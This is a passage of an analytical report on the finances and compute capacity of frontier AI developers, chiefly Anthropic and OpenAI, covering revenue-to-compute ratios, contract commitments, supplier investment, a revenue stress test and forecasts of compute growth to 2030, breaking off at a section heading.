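Customers now pay for all of Anthropic's computing power, while OpenAI still needs investors to pay part of its bill. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. But it has signed contracts for about $900 billion of future spending, and many of its customers can leave with little notice. If half of Anthropic's revenue stopped growing while its compute bill doubled, it could still pay that bill but would have almost nothing left after its other costs.

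### From customers to chip makers

Customers pay developers, developers rent chips from cloud companies, and cloud companies buy the chips from chip makers. The chips and buildings cost money at the start, but the rent arrives over several years, so investors and lenders have to provide the money in the meantime.

Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar it earned in the third quarter on compute and infrastructure, as Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a typical AI data centre. If cloud companies rented out chips at cost, about 35 cents of each dollar Anthropic earned would pay for servers. Cloud companies also take a profit, so the real figure is probably lower.

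Much of the money spent on servers goes to Nvidia. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' share at $60.1 billion. The other $47.5 billion came from specialist AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, which together spent nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

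Hyperscalers can pay for chips with cash from their other businesses, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capex would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the group can keep up that spending only by borrowing, selling shares or using its savings. The companies can still report profits, because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over years even though they pay it upfront.

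Nvidia has also bought far ahead, raising its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion. At its gross margin of about 75%, the products it sold in the quarter cost it roughly $29 billion. The commitments would cover more than three years of sales at the current level, or about a year and a half if sales kept growing by 20% a quarter. Some of the money may not be due for years, but Nvidia clearly expects sales to keep growing.

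### How much of the bill customers cover

Dividing a developer's revenue by its compute spending shows whether customers cover the compute bill. When the ratio is below 1, investors pay the rest.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $16.3 billion | 0.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 0.66 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | 1.4 |
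| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue from customers fell $2.3 billion short of its compute costs in 2025, but was twice those costs by the second quarter of 2026. The ratio's fall to 1.72 in the third quarter may be due more to compute prices than to customer revenue. About $5.0 billion of that quarter's bill was for short-term compute at premium prices. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity would have cost $1.7 billion less at long-term prices, and the ratio would have been about 2.07. The second quarter's bill probably included some expensive short-term compute too, so the premium explains most of the fall at best.

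The ratio would be much higher without research compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving tokens to customers, so its existing business would be very profitable if it stopped developing new models. Anthropic could therefore cut some research spending in a crisis, but a developer that stopped research would soon be selling an outdated model.

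The ratio also leaves out salaries, marketing and other costs. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of OpenAI's total spending in 2025, and revenue covered only about 38% of that spending.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's future compute spending range from under $300 billion to over $900 billion, mostly because they include different contracts. The prospectus of 26 October left the total blank, so journalists added up the deals it described. Anthropic supplied a total in an amendment on 2 November and raised it slightly in another on 10 November.

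| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Amendment of 2 November |
| $389.9 billion | The same minimums as of October, plus SpaceX | First filing |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases, including smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda | First filing |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | First filing |
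| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including deals signed after 30 September | Amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | An updated version of that total | Amendment of 10 November |

The $389.9 billion that Kahn reports can be reconstructed exactly. In the October filing, the minimums were $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The remaining $120.5 billion matches the maximum value of Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX. A week after the filing, Google's minimum had risen to $121.3 billion.

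Sean notes that Anthropic has arranged for more TPU capacity from Google between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The table of obligations does not include this cost, which would bring the largest total to over $1 trillion.

#### How much is take-or-pay

Only the $276.2 billion is clearly take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is a little looser, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

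Spread evenly over the life of the contracts, these minimums come to about $34 billion a year, not far below Anthropic's entire compute spending in the third quarter ($39 billion at an annual rate).

The SpaceX agreements are much less firm, because Anthropic can leave them early. By Cape Fear Advisors' dates, it could exit both by the end of May 2027, after paying at most about $19 billion in rent from December. About $100 billion of the $120.5 billion is therefore optional.

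Most of the remaining commitments are harder to classify. Chip leases normally require fixed payments, and Anthropic has leased one large group of TPUs for five years, so the firm amount is probably well above $276 billion. If the $900.9 billion includes the SpaceX agreements in full, the firm amount is below about $800 billion.

#### When the money is due

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from the latest amendment. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

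The payments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that. To pay $117 billion a year and keep its third-quarter ratio of revenue to compute spending, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

### What customers have promised in return

At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had yet to record, according to Kahn, or about 15% of what Anthropic owes over 12 months. The timing of this revenue is uncertain because it depends partly on customers' usage (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026).

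Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering companies cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make its revenue safer but lower the price it gets for each token. They also pass some of the risk to customers, who may be reluctant to accept it when cheaper models come out every few months.

According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its compute purchases on a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects demand to exceed the plan about nine times in ten. A company that plans this way will usually have too few chips and will have to rent more at short notice, which fits what happened in 2026. The premium it pays for short-term compute is part of the cost of the policy. Outsiders can't tell whether $900 billion of commitments is still cautious, because that depends on Anthropic's own forecasts.

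### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI's published totals are spending plans, which it can revise more easily than contracts. In February 2026 it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation for a computing deal put the figure at $856 billion, 43% higher, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Part of the difference may be because the July figure covers "infrastructure" as well as compute.

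The same presentation projected that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. Even if the plan succeeded, OpenAI's revenue would therefore not cover its spending on compute and infrastructure in that period. OpenAI also has to pay staff and other costs, and expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in.

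The July figure for compute spending was $256 billion higher than February's, but the projected cash shortfall fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt and only $46 million of capital expenditure in a quarter. Its partners own the data centres and owe the debt on them, and OpenAI pays them rent.

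This arrangement moves much of the immediate risk to the partners, who would have to find new tenants for very expensive buildings if OpenAI couldn't pay.

### How much suppliers depend on a few developers

Cloud companies publish a backlog, the value of signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled. Amazon Web Services' backlog was about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum commitment accounted for 19% of it. Sean points out that most backlogs can shrink when a customer slows down, whereas Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon set a minimum.

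However, a backlog becomes revenue only when the supplier delivers. Microsoft said in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late, and Anthropic can cancel what Microsoft fails to deliver. A minimum spending commitment is also worth little if the customer goes bankrupt.

Nvidia depends less directly on one AI developer, apparently OpenAI, because the revenue it attributes to that developer comes through cloud companies. A fall in OpenAI's spending would reduce Nvidia's sales only after the cloud companies had cut their orders.

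### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Suppliers also return money to developers by buying their shares. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC bought about $26.0 billion of its shares in a separate sale (Anthropic, 2026). All seven supply chips, parts of chips or cloud services. The money would pay Anthropic's compute bill for about eight months at the third-quarter rate.

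For example, Google invests in Anthropic, Anthropic rents Google's TPUs, Google pays Broadcom to make the TPUs, and Broadcom buys Anthropic shares. Each payment buys something real, but suppliers may be paying for their own sales. Chip orders would then be weaker evidence of demand than they appear, because part of the money came from the seller.

Some of the funding depends on how well the business does.

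- Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and can invest up to $5.0 billion more. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon also provides a credit facility, which opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity.
- Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.
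- Broadcom's $42 billion of notes cover rent for Anthropic's chips. The 9% interest compounds instead of requiring cash payments, so any amount borrowed grows by about half in five years.

The condition on Google's money matters most in a stall, because Anthropic could lose revenue and funding at the same time if it missed its targets. Broadcom's notes would help then by postponing cash payments, but they leave Anthropic with a larger debt later.

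Nvidia invests on a larger scale. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). Its investments include OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' debts and other obligations, including $105 billion for a single data centre project in Ohio, and promised $32 billion to "neoclouds", small firms that buy Nvidia chips and rent them out. With the $390 billion for supplies, this brings Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers to $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

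Some of the demand for Nvidia's chips may be circular, meaning that Nvidia itself supplies the money. Its purchases of shares in other companies averaged about $19 billion a quarter, compared with revenue of $115.8 billion in the latest quarter. Even if all of that money had come back as chip orders, most of Nvidia's revenue would have come from other sources. The effect of its guarantees is harder to judge, because they cost Nvidia nothing until a borrower fails to pay but may make possible purchases that lenders would otherwise refuse to finance.

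Anthropic's demand for compute no longer depends on its suppliers' money. In 2025 its revenue did not cover the cost of its compute, so investors, including some suppliers, paid for part of it. By the third quarter of 2026, customers paid for all of it. Supplier funding still affects how far ahead Anthropic can commit to compute. Such funding matters more at OpenAI, whose revenue is not expected to cover its compute for some years.

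### A stress test

A simple calculation illustrates what could happen if part of Anthropic's revenue stalled. It starts from rounded third-quarter figures of $17 billion in revenue and $9.9 billion in compute costs, and assumes that the compute bill doubles to $19.8 billion a quarter. This is not a forecast, but the doubling is realistic because the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes over 12 months already averages $17.7 billion a quarter.

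| What happens to revenue | Revenue (billions) | Ratio to compute | Surplus over compute (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with compute at $9.9 billion | $17.0 | 1.72 | $7.1 |
| All of it doubles | $34.0 | 1.72 | $14.2 |
| Subscriptions stay flat, usage charges double | $30.4 | 1.54 | $10.6 |
| Half stays flat, half doubles | $25.5 | 1.29 | $5.7 |
| Usage charges stay flat, subscriptions double | $20.6 | 1.04 | $0.8 |
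| All of it stays flat | $17.0 | 0.86 | –$2.8 |

If half of the revenue stalls, total revenue still grows by 50%, but the surplus falls from $7.1 billion to $5.7 billion because compute spending grows faster. A stall in subscriptions alone would do little damage, since they provide only about 21% of revenue, but a stall in usage charges would remove nearly the whole surplus.

The surplus also has to pay for costs other than compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic had a $7.1 billion surplus over compute but an operating loss of $567 million, so its other costs were about $7.7 billion. Those included a $2.0 billion charge for donations, which used no cash. The remaining $5.7 billion is the same as the surplus when half of the revenue stalls, so in that case Anthropic would roughly break even in cash terms if its other costs did not grow, though they probably would.

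The calculation assumes the stall affects only one part of the business. But demand from different customers tends to move together, so the outcomes in the bottom rows of the table are more likely than if the sources of revenue were independent.

Moving chips from research to serving customers works well for Anthropic when customers want more than it can serve, as in the spring of 2026, but it would do little in a stall because the extra capacity would have no buyers. The company would have to cut its research compute or pay for it from savings, and most of the $17.7 billion a quarter would be due either way.

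### Is the spending a bubble?

Sceptics argue that the whole chain depends on growth continuing. Cloud companies are spending more than their businesses bring in, developers have committed to far more spending than their customers have, and suppliers are financing some of their own sales. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, while its compute bill kept rising quickly. The company wrote in its prospectus, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

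A slowdown would also affect the same companies in several ways. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" because it would lose chip sales and its investments would fall in value. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in 2025 but had already fallen to $3.7 trillion by 18 November 2026.

#### Anthropic's reserves

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its reported net loss of about $80 billion for the half-year came from an accounting rule. As Anthropic's shares rose in value, so did the notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the company had to record that increase as a loss.

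Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion. The public offering and the sale to suppliers added $117.6 billion before fees. In total, it had access to about $264 billion, nearly four times what it owes in the first 12 months.

Anthropic's reserves could cover a stall in revenue for years. Suppose revenue stays at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, other costs don't grow, and Anthropic buys no compute beyond its commitments. Over those 17 quarters it would take in about $288 billion, spend $96 billion on other costs and owe $452 billion under its compute contracts. Its reserves would just cover the $260 billion gap. If revenue fell by a third and stayed there, the reserves would run out around the end of 2029.

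These calculations ignore interest, taxes and the chance to sell more shares. They also assume that Anthropic would have no savings left in 2030 and another $449 billion of commitments. But they show that a stall of a year or two would probably not make Anthropic default, though the company would have to stop signing new contracts.

#### Will lenders keep paying?

When Anthropic announced its first large data centre programme, a $50 billion plan, in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. It could not have paid for the programme on its own, but investors lent nearly $50 billion, much of it before revenue jumped in 2026 (Epoch AI, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026).

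The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. It works as follows.

1. Investors lend to a company created only for this deal, which buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
2. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend much more than the delivered equipment could secure.
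3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange to sell the racks. It then covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.
4. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee, and those lenders get their money back last.

Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, and 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. The difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year on that $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for at most that much, because part of the difference reflects the order in which lenders are repaid.

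Another $15.2 billion of debt is for data centre buildings at five sites, which have 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the sites and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt at one site, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75%, which suggests lenders see a real risk of delays or other problems despite Google's support.

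Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The $4.5 billion is the most direct evidence that investors will risk lending to Anthropic without a guarantee, but it is only 13% of the TPU debt. Most of the debt is instead evidence that investors trust Broadcom and Google. The nearly $50 billion is only about 6% of what Anthropic has now committed to spend.

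Even with a guarantee, the arrangement is less safe against an industry-wide fall in demand for AI than against trouble at Anthropic alone. In an industry-wide slump, Broadcom and Google would have to pay just when their own AI businesses were shrinking, and the racks would be hard to sell because other developers would have spare chips too.

Anthropic's public offering is newer evidence. According to EconoTimes, the company first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The offering grew to 1.127 billion shares, including some from existing shareholders, and they sold at $83. Investors paid this higher price even though Anthropic had already disclosed a quarter of slower growth and an operating loss, so money was not yet scarce for the company in November 2026.

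OpenAI has less protection against a stall because its plan already assumes a large cash shortfall. If its revenue each year were a fifth below the steady path to $350 billion and its spending did not change, the shortfall would grow from $278 billion to roughly $430 billion. OpenAI would have to raise the extra $150 billion or so from investors who had just seen it miss its targets, or persuade its partners to build less.

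## What do forecasts to 2030 imply for the frontier developers?

OpenAI's fleet will probably grow from 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 to between 11 and 28 million at the end of 2027. Research could get a third to half of that compute, though most published forecasts don't separate research from other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, and at recent growth rates they would run out of room to keep doing so between late 2028 and late 2030.

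### What the published forecasts count

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to a report by The Information cited by 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. In July, it raised its projected compute spending to 2030 by a quarter, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

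OpenAI's power and spending targets are consistent. If it has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 30 at the end of 2030, and grows steadily in between, it will use about 70 gigawatt-years of capacity over the five years from 2026. Spending $750 billion on that capacity comes to nearly $11 billion per gigawatt-year. An owner's cost is about $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year before interest and profit, so the plan leaves room for the owner's interest and profit but not for the prices that Anthropic and Google paid for short-term capacity in 2026.

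*Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026), by the market research firm ABI Research, forecasts that cloud customers will use more power for AI inference than for training by 2033. In 2035, it forecasts more than 45 gigawatts for inference and more than 35 for training. Deloitte's two-thirds figure for inference covers all AI chips, whereas ABI Research counts only cloud customers, including frontier developers, which rent a great deal of capacity for research.

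ABI Research's totals look low next to the developers' own plans. OpenAI's planned 30 gigawatts and the 14.8 gigawatts that Anthropic has signed for since October 2025, according to 龙, add up to about 45 gigawatts. That is more than half of what ABI Research expects from all cloud customers in 2035. Either ABI Research expects many of these plans to fall short, or its totals leave out much of the capacity the two companies rent.

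AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, covers the world stock of chips, the largest developer's share, and how that developer divides its compute by use. It is the only one of the four forecasts that connects the world total to research compute.

| Forecast | What it counts | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of world compute | 20% now, about 80% within five years if growth rates hold |
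| OpenAI's targets | Power for its own fleet | Low double-digit gigawatts in 2027, 30 by 2030 |
| ABI Research, 2026 | Power used by cloud customers' AI workloads | Over 80 gigawatts in 2035 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | World stock, the leading company's fleet and its uses | 100 million H100e worldwide and 15–20 million at the leader, end of 2027 |

### How the AI 2027 forecast has done

The forecast is old enough to check against 2025 and most of 2026. For the leading company it assumed OpenAI.

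| Quantity | Forecast | Estimates since |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 53 million if sales follow their trend |
| Leader's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Leader's compute cost in 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leader's revenue in 2025 | $14 billion | $13 billion (OpenAI) |
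| Leader's compute cost in 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion (OpenAI's plan) |
| Leader's share of compute for serving in 2025 | 30% | About 50% (OpenAI), 40% (Anthropic) |

AI 2027's figures for the leading company in 2025 were remarkably accurate, although another table in the same forecast puts the company's compute spending at $12.5 billion instead of $16 billion. The world's total AI compute grew faster than AI 2027 expected. The forecast assumed 2.25-fold growth a year, from 1.65-fold growth in chip production and 1.35-fold growth in efficiency. It also expected AI data centre spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI now expects spending to approach that annual rate in 2026.

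The revenue forecast is harder to score because the leading company changed. AI 2027 forecast that the top company would be earning revenue at a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's rate at just over $40 billion in August, triple the rate a year earlier. Anthropic passed $50 billion over the summer. The forecast was roughly right for OpenAI but too low for Anthropic, which had overtaken it.

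The division of compute by use is the weakest part. AI 2027 itself calls it a best guess and not an informed forecast.

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| The company's own agents doing research | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 28% | 13% |
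| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In AI 2027, serving customers falls from 30% to 13% of the company's compute because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research. At OpenAI, the share used to serve customers rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025. Anthropic's share was 27% in the first half of 2026, which is much closer to the forecast, but the reason was that serving became cheaper.

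The table also shows far more compute going to training runs than to experiments, the reverse of what Denain and Wu found for 2024. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI used 40% of its compute that year for training runs and 4% for experiments. Final runs for released models cost OpenAI roughly $480 million, or 7% of its compute bill. The gap is partly because AI 2027 counts training runs for models that OpenAI never released. But AI 2027 estimates that 24% of the year's compute, worth about $1.3 billion, went to pretraining the next generation of models, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is under $400 million.

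AI 2027 assumed that monitoring would add 5% to the inference being monitored, because a model that costs a tenth as much to run would check half of all tokens. OpenAI's estimate for its agents in August 2026 was about 20%.

### How long the headroom lasts

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI supposes that the share is 20% and that both companies quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. It also supposes that the world total triples every year, as it did in 2025. The two companies' share would then grow by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33), doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five.

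Chip supply constrains the two developers earlier than these shares suggest, because a company that wants to grow has to get most of its chips from new production. A fleet that quadruples every year grows at a continuous rate of ln 4, or 1.39 times its size a year, while a world total that triples grows at ln 3, or 1.10 times. The two developers therefore need a share of new chips 1.26 times their share of existing ones.

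| Years from the start | Share of all working chips | Share of new chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 | 27% | 34% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% |
| 3 | 47% | 60% |
| 4 | 63% | 80% |
| 4.8 | 80% | 100% |

After 4.8 years, the two companies would need every new AI chip in the world. After that, they could grow faster than total production only by taking over chips that other companies already use, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

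That point comes sooner if the world stock grows more slowly, and it now seems to be growing about 2.6-fold a year rather than threefold. With the other assumptions unchanged, OpenAI and Anthropic would need all new chips after 2.9 years, in late 2028, when they would hold 69% of the stock. According to a headline linked by 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, the founder of SemiAnalysis forecasts that two companies will own most of the world's AI compute by 2028. If the two are OpenAI and Anthropic, this fits their compute growing fourfold a year while the world stock grows 2.6-fold, which would take them past half in early 2028.

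The time is shorter still for all five frontier developers combined, which already held about 38% of working chips at the end of 2025. If their fleets quadrupled every year while the world total tripled, they would need every new chip by the middle of 2028. That path is unlikely for the whole group, although their combined fleets grew 4.2-fold in 2025.

Google and Meta could also give their AI laboratories more compute without buying more chips. AI 2027 assumes that by the end of 2027 Google will devote 90% of its chips to frontier AI and Meta 80%. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are 46% and 52%. Moving to the higher shares would, on its own, nearly double Google DeepMind's compute and raise that of Meta's laboratory by half. It would also take chips away from Google's cloud customers and from the systems that rank advertisements, which bring in most of the companies' revenue.

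New rivals will probably take little compute. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives median forecasts for the end of 2028 of 0.7 gigawatts for Thinking Machines Lab and 0.11 gigawatts for Ineffable Intelligence, both young AI companies. Most of the 0.7 gigawatts depends on a single agreement with Nvidia that Thinking Machines Lab may not be able to finance in full.

The main weakness of the headroom argument is the assumption that the rest of the world's chips are available. Epoch AI notes that long-term cloud contracts cover many of them, so taking over more of the stock could be difficult and expensive, and the 2026 rental prices support this. If the other users won't sell, the two companies' growth slows well before they reach 80%.

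Once the headroom is gone, the developers' compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. Keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require total spending on AI chips and data centres to roughly triple every year, assuming each dollar buys 30% more compute than the year before (4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1). Spending would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, when it would equal roughly 9% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, since even constant spending would add chips to the stock for years.

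### Spending trends in late 2026

The newest estimates, from You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), suggest that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million it spent on compute in 2023.

Threefold annual growth in OpenAI's spending, with each dollar buying 30% more compute every year, gives 3.9-fold annual growth in compute. That matches the roughly fourfold annual growth of its fleet in 2024 and 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, which would continue the threefold growth in spending.

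Anthropic's fleet has probably grown more slowly than its spending this year. To keep growing fourfold a year from 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, it needed about 2.8 million by the middle of the third quarter. Its bill of $9.9 billion would have covered that many only at an average of about $1.60 per H100e-hour. Half of the bill went on short-term compute, and Anthropic seems to have paid $3 or more per H100e-hour for some of it. Its Trainium chips are cheap, but perhaps not cheap enough to bring the average down to $1.60.

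Anthropic's contracts wouldn't cover fourfold growth for long either. About $448 billion of its commitments fall before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). If its spending kept quadrupling, Anthropic would spend that sum by about August 2028. To stay on trend, it would have to keep signing large new deals, as it has been doing. According to 龙, it told investors in December 2025 that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion.

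Some of the contracted capacity may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that can end early. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027, so most of the risk comes after that.

### A forecast by use for OpenAI

The worked example uses OpenAI, which has the best public evidence.

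1. Start with the fleet at the end of 2025, 1.74 million H100e. Research had about half of it, or 0.87 million.
2. Choose a growth rate for the fleet. At four times a year, the fleet reaches 28 million H100e at the end of 2027. At 2.5 times a year, it reaches 11 million.
3. Choose a share for research at the end of the period. The growth of any one use is then:

growth in the use = growth in the fleet × (new share ÷ old share)

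If the fleet grows fourfold in a year while research falls from a half to a third of it, and serving uses the rest, research compute still grows 2.7 times (4 × ⅓ ÷ ½) and serving compute grows 5.3 times. If the fleet grows only 2.5 times, with the same change in shares, research compute grows 1.7 times and serving compute 3.3 times.

Growth of 2.5 times a year is a low estimate for OpenAI's compute, because it is only the growth in power needed to meet the company's target of going from 1.9 gigawatts to 12 in two years. If computing power per watt also improves by 30% a year, compute grows about 3.3 times a year and the fleet reaches 19 million H100e. Even if every new chip were only as efficient as a GB200, 12 gigawatts would run about 14 million H100e. The 11 million that 2.5-fold growth gives would mean that OpenAI had missed its target by a few gigawatts.

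| Fleet growth a year | Fleet at end of 2027 (million H100e) | Research, if it gets half | Research, if it gets a third | Serving, if it gets two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 28 | 14 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| 3.3 times | 19 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| 2.5 times | 11 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 7.3 |

Even in the table's worst case, research has about four times as much compute as it had at the end of 2025, and in the best case it has 16 times as much.

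#### Which input matters most

The growth rate of the fleet matters most to how much compute research gets by 2030, because it compounds. Over one year, the share given to research matters about as much. Research gets 1.6 times as much compute if the fleet grows fourfold instead of 2.5-fold, and 1.5 times as much if it is given half of the fleet instead of a third, so a 12-month forecast needs both numbers. Over two years, the difference from growth rises to 2.6 times, while the difference from the split stays at 1.5. By 2030, growth would far outweigh everything else.

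The starting point is also uncertain. With fourfold growth, Epoch AI's interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e would lead to a fleet of 20 to 35 million. But comparing next year's progress with this year's depends on how fast research compute grows, which this uncertainty doesn't affect.

The inputs are also linked, because strong demand speeds up the fleet's growth but lowers research's share, and weak demand does the opposite. The likely range for research is therefore narrower than the table's, from 5.4 million (slow growth, half for research) to 9.3 million (fast growth, a third for research). The bad case of 3.6 million would require both strong demand and a slow-growing fleet, which could happen if chips, data centres or electricity were in short supply.

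#### The developer's own agents

The research figures include agents working for OpenAI's staff. AI 2027 assumed that such agents would take only 6% of the leading company's compute throughout 2027, because extra agents would not have enough chips for their experiments. Six per cent of a fleet of 28 million H100e is 1.7 million, as much as OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. If research got a third of the fleet, 7.6 million H100e would remain for experiments and training.

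The 6% share for agents is a guess, and recent growth in agent use makes it look low. If agents took 15%, experiments and training would get 5.1 million H100e, a little more than half of the 9.3 million in the table.

#### The same calculation for Anthropic

Anthropic's split moved in the other direction. Research took about 60% of its compute spending in 2025, and everything other than serving took about 73% in the first half of 2026. If its fleet quadruples in 2026 and the 73% holds, research compute grows by a factor of up to 4.9, nearly twice the growth in the OpenAI example with the same fleet growth. The 4.9 is an upper estimate because the 73% includes compute for other staff work and the split is in dollars.

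If the allocation figures that Anthropic has proposed separated research from serving, an outsider could replace the guesses in step 3 with data.

#### What a total in H100e misses

A forecast of total world compute does not show which developers will use it. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that SpaceX plans to build 10 gigawatts of compute in 2027, a target that analysts consider realistic. Adding all 10 gigawatts to SpaceXAI's fleet could greatly overstate its compute, since SpaceX rents much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

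H100e is also a poor measure of serving capacity, so Epoch AI has made a forecast in agents instead. It estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If OpenAI had a fifth of that memory and used half of it for agents, it could run 3 to 17 million on frontier models. This fivefold range is as wide as the range for OpenAI's research compute, and it mostly reflects uncertainty about how much memory a frontier model needs per agent.

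### From 2027 to 2030

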